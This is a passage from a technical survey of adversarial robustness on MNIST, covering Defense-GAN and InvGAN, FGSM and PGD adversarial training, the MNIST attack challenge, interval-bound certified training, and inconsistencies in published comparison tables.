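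The 3% and the earlier 55% refer to the same nominal budget of 0.0051. Athalye and colleagues describe this figure as the maximum change among their successful attacks, while Jalal and colleagues describe it as the average and apply it as a maximum. If it was an average, the later attack had a stricter limit and still did far better.

The limit is generous, though. Undefended classifiers fail at an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.45, and for some digits a change of 4.0 covers about half the distance to a real image with another label. The result doesn't show how much accuracy Defense-GAN would keep at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 or 2. Neither attack paper gives a figure for an ℓ∞ budget, so the results can't replace the 93.07% at ε = 0.3 with a worst-case number. They do show that Defense-GAN's accuracy in the original white-box tests was high largely because the attacks were ineffective.

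### InvGAN and later tests

Two of Defense-GAN's three designers later worked on a faster version, InvGAN. In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) described the original search as extremely slow and dependent on careful tuning for each dataset. They trained an additional network to estimate the latent code directly from an image. The search starts from this estimate, so it needs no random restarts.

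They also tested both versions with BPDA and with a reparameterisation attack, which uses the new network as a differentiable substitute for the search:

| Attack on MNIST | Defense-GAN | InvGAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% |
| FGSM on the bare classifier, ε = 0.3 | 83% | 78% |
| Carlini-Wagner on the bare classifier | 96% | 99% |
| Reparameterisation | 92% | 92% |
| BPDA | 79% | 87% |

Lin and colleagues report a much higher figure for Defense-GAN under BPDA than the 55% that Athalye and colleagues found, but they don't state the attack's budget, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. They observed that BPDA had to erase parts of strokes to succeed on MNIST, whereas attacks on the bare classifier mostly altered the background. They took the strong noise that BPDA needed on CIFAR-10 as evidence that small changes rarely defeat InvGAN. But BPDA's gradient is only approximate,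 so the attack may need large changes even when smaller ones would succeed.

The FGSM row raises another doubt about the original evaluation. Defense-GAN's accuracy was 83% under an oblivious attack at ε = 0.3, while every classifier in the original paper stayed above 95% under white-box FGSM. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap, but a white-box attack that is less effective than an oblivious one is also a sign of masked gradients.

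Lin and colleagues neither cite the attack by Jalal and colleagues nor test InvGAN against it, although the revision with the 3% result appeared four months before the InvGAN paper. A more accurate search could even make adversarial digits from the generator's range more effective, because it would be more likely to return them unchanged.

Research on purification has since moved largely to diffusion models and colour photographs. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, compares a new purifier with several others on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and EOT. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* cites the attack by Jalal and colleagues as having broken an earlier defence, but does not repeat the experiment. There appears to be no new test of Defense-GAN on MNIST from 2025 or 2026, so its lowest known accuracies are still the 3% and 5% from 2019.

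## Adversarial training with FGSM and with PGD

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. Networks trained on plain FGSM examples can lose all their accuracy under PGD. A PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 still classified 88% of the MNIST test digits correctly at ε = 0.3 after four years of public attempts to break it. Certified training replaces the attack with a mathematical bound, and the best recent networks trained this way have a proven accuracy of about 94% at the same ε.

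### The min-max problem and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(θ, x + δ, k) ]

Here x is a random training image, k is its correct digit and E is the average. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the developer tries to solve the outer minimisation. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change to it can fool the network. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so the developer approximates it with an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for this in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues used PGD.

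One step of PGD training on MNIST goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within ε = 0.3, then run 40 PGD steps of 0.01 against the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, and adjust the parameters to lower it.
5. Discard the attacked images and continue with the next batch.

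The developer has to make new adversarial examples each time because the network has changed. Training doesn't need restarts because each image gets a new random starting point the next time it comes up.

Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At the worst change δ*, no small permitted adjustment of δ raises the loss. A slight change in the parameters may shift δ*, but to a first approximation that shift doesn't affect the loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient at x + δ*. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but ReLU units make the loss non-smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

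A linear classifier shows what such a step does. Suppose again that the classifier outputs "7" when the score Σ wᵢxᵢ + b is positive, and take a pixel that is black in a particular 7 and has a weight of −0.02. In the clean image this pixel has the value 0, so ordinary training on the image leaves its weight unchanged. At ε = 0.1, the attack raises the pixel to 0.1. If the attack as a whole has lowered the probability of "7" to 0.41, the derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is

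−(1 − 0.41) × 0.1 = −0.059

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from −0.02 to about −0.0194. Many such steps shrink the weights that an attacker could exploit with small changes. If the pixel is usually white in 3s, training on images of 3s pushes the weight the other way, so the classifier keeps it.

### Why training on FGSM examples can fail

PGD training with 40 attack steps takes 41 gradient computations per update, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training. This gave developers a good reason to prefer FGSM. Comparison tables often call both methods "adversarial training", so a low figure under that name may apply only to the FGSM version.

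Mądry and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 of the 255 colour levels. These are the results for the smaller of their two networks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones but misclassified every image under PGD. FGSM can make images easier to classify because it uses the correct label to compute its changes and produces only a narrow range of them. The network can then learn to recognise the label from the change itself, which researchers call label leaking. Mądry and colleagues found FGSM training useless at large perturbation budgets but reasonable at small ones, where the loss is nearly linear and FGSM finds almost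 the same examples as PGD.

Gradient masking is a closely related explanation. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network learns to make its gradient useless to the attacker. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming more accurate throughout the permitted region, or by curving the loss surface so that FGSM's single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation.

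The curved loss from the discussion of FGSM illustrates the second possibility. For a black pixel raised by δ, it was

L(δ) = 0.4 + 6δ − 20δ²

FGSM at ε = 0.3 steps past the loss peak at δ = 0.15 to a point where the loss is no higher than on the clean image. Training on this example therefore doesn't reveal that the classifier is wrong at the peak. PGD finds the peak, so PGD training lowers the loss there.

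### FGSM training with a random start

*Fast is better than free* (2020) revived FGSM training with a small change. The attacker first moves to a random point within the budget, then takes the single step from there. According to its abstract, networks trained this way are as robust as PGD-trained ones and take much less computation to train.

On the curved loss above, suppose the attacker starts at a random δ between 0 and 0.3 and takes a step of 0.1. For about 93% of starting points, the step ends in the region where the classifier is wrong, so training would usually expose the error. A step of 0.3 never ends in that region, because every start below 0.15 leads to 0.3 and every start above 0.15 leads to 0, and the loss is 0.4 at both ends.

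*Fast is better than free* reports that too large a step in real training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD on the training data suddenly drops to 0%. Starting FGSM from the clean image can also cause it, and some learning-rate schedules and training lengths make it more likely. Because the drop is abrupt, the developer can partly avoid it by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when that accuracy collapses.

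The paper suggested that a random start helps because it makes the training examples more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that a random start makes the average change shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. The effect is easy to calculate if one ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. Plain FGSM makes a change of ℓ2 length 8.4 at ε = 0.3. With a random start and a step of ε, about half of the pixels end at the edge of the budget and the others are spread evenly between 0 and ε. The average squared change per pixel is

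½ε² + ½ · (ε²/3) = ⅔ε²

so the length is only about 6.9. With a step of 2ε, every pixel reaches the edge regardless of where it started, and the length is 8.4 again. This fits the observation that large steps bring the collapse back.

A random start does not prevent the collapse at larger ε either. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% accuracy for FGSM training with a random start and 30.65% for PGD training, both against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

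On MNIST, the method avoided a collapse but was less robust than it first appeared. The classifier from *Fast is better than free* had 98.50% clean accuracy and a published accuracy of 88.77% under attack at ε = 0.3, close to the 89.62% then listed for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the two classifiers' accuracies fell to 82.93% and 88.50%. This gap of more than five percentage points had not appeared under PGD, and the training methods may not explain all of it, because the two classifiers came from different groups.

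### The PGD-trained network on MNIST

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Each convolutional layer is followed by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. After PGD training at the same ε, its accuracy on clean images was 98.8%.

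They then tested the trained network with white-box attacks at ε = 0.3:

| White-box attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD, targeted at a wrong digit | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
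| The same, with κ = 50 | 40 | 1 | 93.9% |

For black-box attacks, they computed adversarial examples on other networks and relied on transfer. One source was a copy with the same architecture and training method but a different random initialisation, and the other had a different architecture:

| Black-box attack | Source | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Copy | 1 | 1 | 96.8% |
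| PGD | Copy | 40 | 1 | 96.0% |
| PGD | Copy | 100 | 20 | 95.7% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | Copy | 40 | 1 | 97.0% |
| The same, with κ = 50 | Copy | 40 | 1 | 96.4% |
| FGSM | Other architecture | 1 | 1 | 95.4% |
| PGD | Other architecture | 40 | 1 | 96.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, κ = 50 | Other architecture | not stated | not stated | 95.7% |

The strongest PGD attack reduced accuracy to 89.3% when the attacker knew the network's parameters. It reduced accuracy only to 95.7% when the attacker knew how the network was trained but not its parameters, and had to use a copy trained the same way.

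Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues began with a very small network, with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images alone, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

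They also looked at how the trained network resists the attack, and found that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. Because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, this is very effective. Consider a filter that computes

max(0, x − 0.3)

The attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, so the filter still outputs 0 and none of the noise reaches the rest of the network. A white pixel can fall to 0.7, but the filter still outputs 0.4, so the pen strokes remain visible.

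Thresholding removes real adversarial examples, but it can also mask gradients. Below the threshold, the filter's output is constant and its derivative is zero, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient which black pixels to brighten. Mądry and colleagues suspect that this is why PGD overestimated the network's robustness to ℓ2 changes. The thresholds also suit the budget used in training, and accuracy drops sharply when ε is slightly above 0.3.

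### The MNIST challenge

In *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited others to attack a network trained in this way. They published the training code and architecture but kept the parameters secret. Contestants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The organisers released the parameters in October 2017 and kept a list of white-box attacks open from that November until May 2022.

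The challenge network probably comes from a different training run than the network in the paper. Its accuracy under FGSM was 96.36%, compared with 95.6% in the paper, and FGSM normally involves no randomness that could explain the difference. The two sets of figures should therefore not be combined into one series.

Accuracy under black-box attack fell within three months. PGD examples from an ordinary network left accuracy at 96.81%. Examples made against three adversarially trained copies at once lowered it to 93.54%, and AdvGAN, which uses a generative network to produce the perturbations, lowered it to 92.76%. The copies were better substitutes than the ordinary network, presumably because they had learned filters similar to the target's.

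The white-box list covers a longer period. These are some of its entries:

| White-box attack | Submitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Logit difference, best wrong digit for each image | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
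| PGD with more varied starting points | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Accuracy fell by 1.62 percentage points, or 162 of the 10,000 digits, between the organisers' best attack and the last entry. Adding restarts to PGD had lowered it by almost twice as much on the first day. The later attacks used quite different methods but ended within a percentage point of one another, which suggests that few adversarial examples remain to be found, though the attacks might all have missed the same ones.

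Without any tuning, AutoAttack reduced this network's accuracy to 88.50%, within half a percentage point of the best specialised attack. Its Square Attack component, which uses no gradients, on its own reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while its two gradient-based Auto-PGD attacks each reduced it only to 90.57%. Some gradient masking is likely when a gradient-free attack beats gradient-based ones, and the threshold filters are a plausible cause. The masking accounted for only about two percentage points of this network's apparent robustness, but it accounted for nearly all the apparent robustness of many broken defences.

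### Certified training with interval bounds

All these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change alters the answer, and interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such a proof. It replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the resulting range for each unit of the network.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs between −1 and 1:

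y = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves, without testing any inputs, that y is never negative.

For a layer that computes Wx + b, suppose the inputs have a centre c and may vary by up to r on either side. The outputs then have

centre Wc + b and radius |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU units that follow replace any negative lower or upper limit with zero. At the end, the verifier checks the difference between the correct digit's logit and each of the others. If all nine differences have a lower limit above zero, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

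On a linear classifier, this gives the same worst case as FGSM. The earlier classifier for 3s and 7s had weights with an ℓ1 norm of 15.68 and gave one 7 a score of 1.2. At ε = 0.05, the score can change by at most 0.784, so it stays positive and the answer is certified. At ε = 0.1, the score can change by up to 1.568, which is enough to make it negative, so the answer is no longer certified.

In deeper networks the intervals are usually too wide, because the method ignores how units depend on each other. For example, if two units both equal x and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method gives an interval from −2 to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the intervals in an ordinary network soon become too wide to prove anything.

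Certified training makes the intervals useful by including them in the loss. The developer takes the lowest possible logit margins, computes the cross-entropy from them, and trains the network to reduce it. For a given image,

loss on the PGD example ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

PGD training reduces the loss on the adversarial examples that PGD finds, which can be low even if others remain. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a low enough bound proves that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given image. This strongly restricts the network, which usually lowers clean accuracy. Certified training is also unstable at first, so developers begin with clean images and raise ε gradually from zero.

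Newer methods combine PGD with interval bounds. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss. SABR uses PGD to find a point with high loss and computes intervals only for a small box around it. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimate of the worst-case loss partly cancels PGD's underestimate. A low value of these mixed losses does not prove that the network is robust, so the developer runs a separate verifier after training. The strongest verifiers split the problem for a difficult image into cases, for example by whether a particular ReLU unit is active, and calculate tighter bounds for each case.

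### The best certified figures

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods on one architecture, with more careful tuning than in the original papers, and presented the results at a 2025 conference. They checked the certificates with a strong verifier and also attacked the networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, later used an automated search for good training settings at ε = 0.3. The table gives the highest certified accuracies from both papers, beside simpler methods for comparison:

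| ε (ℓ∞) | Training | Source | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.58% |
| 0.1 | Interval bounds | Mao and colleagues | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% |
| 0.1 | PGD | Mao and colleagues | 99.47% | none proved | 98.97% |
| 0.3 | Interval bounds | Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52% | 94.00% | not given |
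| 0.3 | TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
| 0.3 | Interval bounds | Mao and colleagues | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% |
| 0.3 | PGD | Mao and colleagues | 99.43% | none proved | 93.83% |

The TAPS network's robust accuracy is between 98.52% and 98.58% at ε = 0.1, a range of about six test images, and between 93.95% and 94.66% at ε = 0.3. The lower figure in each range is certified, so no attack within that budget can reduce accuracy below it. The TAPS network is therefore more robust at ε = 0.3 than the challenge network, whose robust accuracy at that budget is at most 88.00%.

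PGD training also does much better on the newer architecture, where it kept 93.83% under AutoAttack, slightly below the certified figure for TAPS. EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training, kept 95.02% and could be more robust than any of the certified networks, but these results can't confirm that because the verifier proved nothing about it. "None proved" means that the verifier failed on each of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds per digit, which is not evidence that those digits are vulnerable. At ε = 0.1, too, the PGD-trained network may be the more robust one.

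The difference between 93.95% and 94.00% is too small to matter, since Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 percentage points as insignificant because results vary that much between training runs. Both groups also chose their training settings using the test set, which makes the results look better than they would on new digits. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice clearly problematic. When they tuned on separate validation images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse, but they did not run this check on MNIST.

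Progress at ε = 0.3 has been slow. The plain interval method reached 93.10% in 2021, and better tuning has since raised it to 94.00%. Because all the leading methods now perform similarly, Kaulen and colleagues suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

A certified figure also depends on the verifier. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), two verifiers examined the same 300 MNIST images at ε = 0.2. For a network trained with interval bounds, an established verifier certified 81.67% and a new one certified 83.33%, while accuracy under PGD was 86.00%. The new verifier proved five more images robust, and eight remained undecided. The network itself had not changed. (It was much less robust than those in the table above, which keep almost 94% at a larger budget.)

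### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that these guarantees are weaker than their name suggests. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance of the image, not that the prediction is correct. A classifier that answers "1" for every image would be certified on all of them and wrong on about nine in ten.

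This is not a problem on a test set, because the labels are known and certified accuracy counts only correct answers. A deployed system has no labels, and the certificate cannot show whether someone has already tampered with the image. If an attacker exceeds the budget and changes some pixels of a 7 by 0.5, so that it is classified as a 3, the altered image may lie well inside the region of 3s. The verifier would then certify the wrong answer at ε = 0.3.

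Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate covers only one kind of change. An ℓ∞ certificate, for example, gives little protection against a small rotation or against changes measured in another norm. Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, because they show where searching is pointless. Operators who take the word "guarantee" at face value and drop other precautions may end up with what Cullen and colleagues call "security theater".

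They acknowledge the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none. They answer that such a guarantee could make operators careless, but offer no measurements of this. Their technical points are stronger, and they limit what a figure such as 94.00% means. It is a proven minimum for one network on the MNIST test digits, against an attacker who changes no pixel by more than 0.3.

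## Published side-by-side comparisons at a fixed budget

Several papers compare purifiers with adversarial training on MNIST at a fixed budget, and a purifier is far ahead in most of their tables. Much of that lead arises because the attacks were usually oblivious, meaning the attacker ignored the purifier, and because the adversarially trained baseline was much weaker than networks other researchers had already published. Recent adversarially trained and certified networks do better under white-box attacks than these purifiers do under oblivious ones.

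### Two tables from 2022

Kalaria published one comparison in May 2022, and Kalaria and colleagues published a revised one in August. Both use ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. R-FGSM is another name for RAND+FGSM, and CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose result they clip to the budget. These are the accuracies from May:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Kalaria's purifier |
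|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 95% | 97% |
| FGSM | 26.9% | 65.1% | 87.5% | 63% | 88.7% |
| R-FGSM | 26.9% | 65.1% | 87.5% | 63% | 88.7% |
| PGD | 12.94% | 35.4% | 83% | 65% | 88.6% |
| CW | 15.08% | 28% | 65.6% | 85% | 90.7% |

By August, the purifier was APuDAE, which uses a denoising autoencoder instead of a variational one:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Defense-GAN | MagNet | APuDAE |
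|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 82.2% | 96.9% | 95% | 97.3% |
| FGSM | 26.9% | 65.1% | 94.9% | 69% | 96.4% |
| R-FGSM | 26.9% | 65.1% | 94.5% | 65% | 96.2% |
| PGD | 12.94% | 35.4% | 93.9% | 49% | 95.1% |
| CW | 0% | 28% | 93.6% | 45% | 95.3% |

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, MagNet fell from 85% in May to 45% in August, while Defense-GAN rose from 65.6% to 93.6%. Every figure for adversarial training stayed the same.

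Kalaria and colleagues do not explain these changes. The August attack may have been stronger, since it fooled the undefended classifier on every digit. That could explain part of MagNet's fall, but not Defense-GAN's rise. A longer or better-tuned search could explain why Defense-GAN's clean accuracy also rose by six points. If the attack changed, the adversarial training results should have changed too, so the August table may repeat those results from May.

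In May, FGSM and R-FGSM also gave identical accuracies in all five columns. R-FGSM starts with a random step, so separate runs would normally differ on at least a few dozen of the 10,000 digits. In August, the two attacks gave different accuracies for the three purifiers but still gave identical ones in the other two columns.

APuDAE's lead over Defense-GAN under PGD is 1.2 points. To save time, Kalaria ran Defense-GAN on 1,000 digits in his detection tests. If the August comparison also used 1,000 digits, the standard error of Defense-GAN's 93.9% would be about 0.8 points, and the lead would be too small to show which purifier did better.

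The undefended classifier was unusually fragile, keeping 26.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1. The small network that Hummel and colleagues trained kept 84.62%, and Lindqvist and Izmailov (2020) report 81.18% for theirs in *Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. Kalaria's detection tests used ResNet-18, a much deeper network, which kept 17.87% under PGD at ε = 0.1. If the comparison tables also use ResNet-18, that could explain the fragility.

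### What the attacker knew in the 2022 tests

Kalaria and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker has the classifier's weights, but they also call the setting grey-box because the attacker knows nothing about the defence model. The attacks are therefore oblivious, and the Defense-GAN, MagNet and APuDAE columns do not show how the purifiers would perform against an attacker who accounts for them.

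Kalaria and colleagues don't say whether the attacks in the adversarial training column used the gradients of the adversarially trained network (a white-box attack) or those of the original classifier. They specify only that the 35.4% under PGD comes from a plain BIM attack. The sharp drop from 65.1% under FGSM to 35.4% under PGD suggests a white-box attack, because examples made in many small steps often transfer poorly between networks. If so, adversarial training faced a harder test than the purifiers.

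The baseline is also a poor example of adversarial training. At the same budget, the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues had 99.47% accuracy on clean images and 98.97% under a white-box attack, while APuDAE had 95.1% under an oblivious PGD attack. If the table had used that network as its baseline, adversarial training would have come first despite facing the harder test.

Kalaria and colleagues do not name the attack they used in training, writing only that they produced the results in the way the MagNet paper describes. The low accuracy under PGD would fit training on FGSM examples, and when they criticize adversarial training elsewhere in the paper, they discuss FGSM training. They also describe ε = 0.1 as the budget in most papers, citing Samangouei and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues, but both groups mainly tested MNIST at ε = 0.3.

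Two of the baseline figures also appear in the Defense-GAN paper's results for adversarial training, where 65.1% is one classifier's accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 and 28.0% is another's under the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack. Neither 2022 text explains the match. The other two figures, 82.2% and 35.4%, do not appear in those results, which include no PGD attack.

### Defense-GAN's comparison at ε = 0.3

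Samangouei and colleagues compared Defense-GAN with MagNet and FGSM training on four classifiers. A and C have two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. B has three convolutional layers and randomly drops a fifth of the pixels during training. D has no convolutional layers, only two fully connected layers of 200 units. These are the white-box results, with ε = 0.3 for the two FGSM attacks and no budget for the Carlini-Wagner attack:

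| Attack | Classifier | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A | 21.7% | 98.8% | 19.1% | 65.1% |
| FGSM | B | 2.2% | 95.6% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| FGSM | C | 33.1% | 98.9% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| FGSM | D | 3.8% | 98.0% | 9.4% | 73.2% |
| RAND+FGSM | A | 17.9% | 98.8% | 17.1% | 77.4% |
| RAND+FGSM | B | 1.7% | 94.4% | 9.1% | 13.8% |
| RAND+FGSM | C | 10.3% | 98.5% | 15.1% | 90.7% |
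| RAND+FGSM | D | 5.0% | 98.0% | 11.5% | 53.9% |
| CW, ℓ2 | A | 14.1% | 98.9% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| CW, ℓ2 | B | 3.2% | 91.6% | 3.4% | 28.0% |
| CW, ℓ2 | C | 12.6% | 98.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| CW, ℓ2 | D | 3.2% | 98.3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without an attack, accuracy is 99.7% for A, 96.2% for B, 99.6% for C and 99.2% for D. Samangouei and colleagues do not list this accuracy separately for MagNet or for the FGSM-trained networks.

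Defense-GAN leads in every row, but later attacks that targeted its search lowered its accuracy to 3%. The comparison also uses a weak adversarial training baseline. Three of the four FGSM-trained networks kept between 65% and 79% accuracy under FGSM, and network B kept only 6.0%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 95.6% under FGSM at the same budget.

MagNet did worse than no defence in half of the rows, but this version differs considerably from the published one. Its encoder has up to 256 filters per layer and compresses each image to 128 numbers, while Meng and Chen's networks have three filters per layer. Samangouei and colleagues also describe a reformer for it but no detectors.

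The Carlini-Wagner attack in this test was also weak. It ran for 100 steps and fixed the constant c at 100 instead of searching for the best value. Undefended classifier A still labelled 14.1% of the attacked digits correctly, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own version succeeded on every image against ordinary MNIST networks.

In the black-box test, the attacker made FGSM examples on a substitute network. The second letter in each pair below gives the substitute's architecture, and E is D without dropout. The Defense-GAN column is for classifiers trained on its reconstructions, and the last two columns are for training at two different budgets:

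| Classifier and substitute | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | FGSM training, ε = 0.3 | FGSM training, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 63.43% | 93.12% | 69.37% | 96.54% | 62.23% |
| A, E | 54.32% | 91.39% | 67.10% | 96.68% | 93.27% |
| B, B | 28.16% | 90.57% | 56.87% | 20.92% | 34.41% |
| B, E | 21.28% | 88.41% | 46.27% | 11.20% | 33.54% |
| C, B | 66.48% | 93.57% | 75.71% | 98.34% | 92.08% |
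| C, E | 80.50% | 92.23% | 67.60% | 98.43% | 97.55% |
| D, B | 46.41% | 92.72% | 68.17% | 76.67% | 85.14% |
| D, E | 39.31% | 91.64% | 60.73% | 76.76% | 71.29% |

FGSM training at ε = 0.3 beat Defense-GAN by three to six percentage points on classifiers A and C. On classifier B, it did worse than no defence, with accuracy as low as 11.20%. The same network also failed under white-box FGSM, so its training may have gone wrong. Its accuracy on clean images would help to settle this.

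Defense-GAN had higher accuracy in the white-box test than in the black-box test on all four classifiers, which is a sign of masked gradients. Classifier A's accuracy was 98.8% under white-box FGSM but 93.12% and 91.39% under black-box examples from the two substitute models. The FGSM-trained networks showed the normal pattern of lower accuracy under the white-box attack on every classifier, although Samangouei and colleagues had suggested that gradient masking tends to make adversarial training work better against white-box attacks.

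### PuVAE's comparison at ε = 0.3

Hwang and colleagues tested the same kinds of defence on two other classifiers, also named A and B. Their FGSM-type attacks aimed at a random wrong digit with ε = 0.3, and their Carlini-Wagner attack took 100 steps:

| Attack | Classifier | No defence | Adversarial training | MagNet | Defense-GAN | PuVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A | 12.46% | 78.57% | 26.90% | 85.29% | 81.33% |
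| Iterative FGSM | A | 0.00% | 91.72% | 72.48% | 87.40% | 92.33% |
| RAND+FGSM | A | 10.64% | 84.21% | 32.34% | 89.02% | 82.70% |
| CW, ℓ2 | A | 0.43% | 18.80% | 18.80% | 90.04% | 90.80% |
| FGSM | B | 28.85% | 88.49% | 71.70% | 86.03% | 88.25% |
| Iterative FGSM | B | 0.04% | 93.56% | 86.29% | 88.55% | 92.25% |
| RAND+FGSM | B | 6.42% | 88.44% | 41.66% | 89.76% | 85.03% |
| CW, ℓ2 | B | 0.59% | 19.20% | 19.10% | 90.76% | 92.92% |

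PuVAE and Defense-GAN each lead in three rows, and adversarial training leads in two. Without a defense, the classifiers were 99.51% and 99.29% accurate on clean digits, but Hwang and colleagues do not report how PuVAE affects that accuracy.

Every defended system, including PuVAE, did better under iterative FGSM than under one-step FGSM. For the purifiers, poor transfer of examples made against the undefended classifier would explain this. The adversarially trained networks show the same pattern, so they may also have been tested on examples made against that classifier. If so, the adversarial training column here measures accuracy on transferred examples, while the 2022 tables may measure white-box accuracy. That could help explain why accuracy stayed above 91% under iterative attacks here but fell to 35.4% in 2022 at a third of the budget.

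Hwang and colleagues chose targeted attacks because they assumed that these are harder to defend against. Untargeted attacks are usually a better test of a defence, because the attacker can aim for whichever wrong digit is easiest to reach. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a classifier that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, but the reverse need not hold.

### Why the tables disagree

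MagNet shows how far apart results with the same label can be. These are its published accuracies on MNIST under attacks that the various papers call Carlini-Wagner:

| Source | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen | Oblivious, rejection counts as correct | 99.5% |
| Kalaria | Oblivious, clipped to ε = 0.1 | 85% |
| Kalaria and colleagues | Oblivious, clipped to ε = 0.1 | 45% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Oblivious, 100 steps | 18.8% and 19.1% |
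| Samangouei and colleagues | White-box, 100 steps | 2.1% to 3.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | Grey-box, through 32 substitute autoencoders | at most 1% |

The attacks in the 2022 tables have a third of the ℓ∞ budget used in the older tables. The 2022 Carlini-Wagner attacks also have an ℓ∞ limit, while the older tables use the ℓ2 version with no limit and do not report how large the changes were. A defence could therefore score lower in the older tables because the attacker made bigger changes.

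The choice of classifier can affect accuracy as much as tripling the attack budget. Under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, the undefended classifiers of Samangouei and colleagues had accuracies between 2.2% and 33.1%. The undefended classifier in the 2022 tables had an accuracy of 26.9% at ε = 0.1. The MagNet baselines also vary, from tiny networks with detectors to a large reformer without any, and Hwang and colleagues gave Defense-GAN 20 restarts instead of the usual ten.

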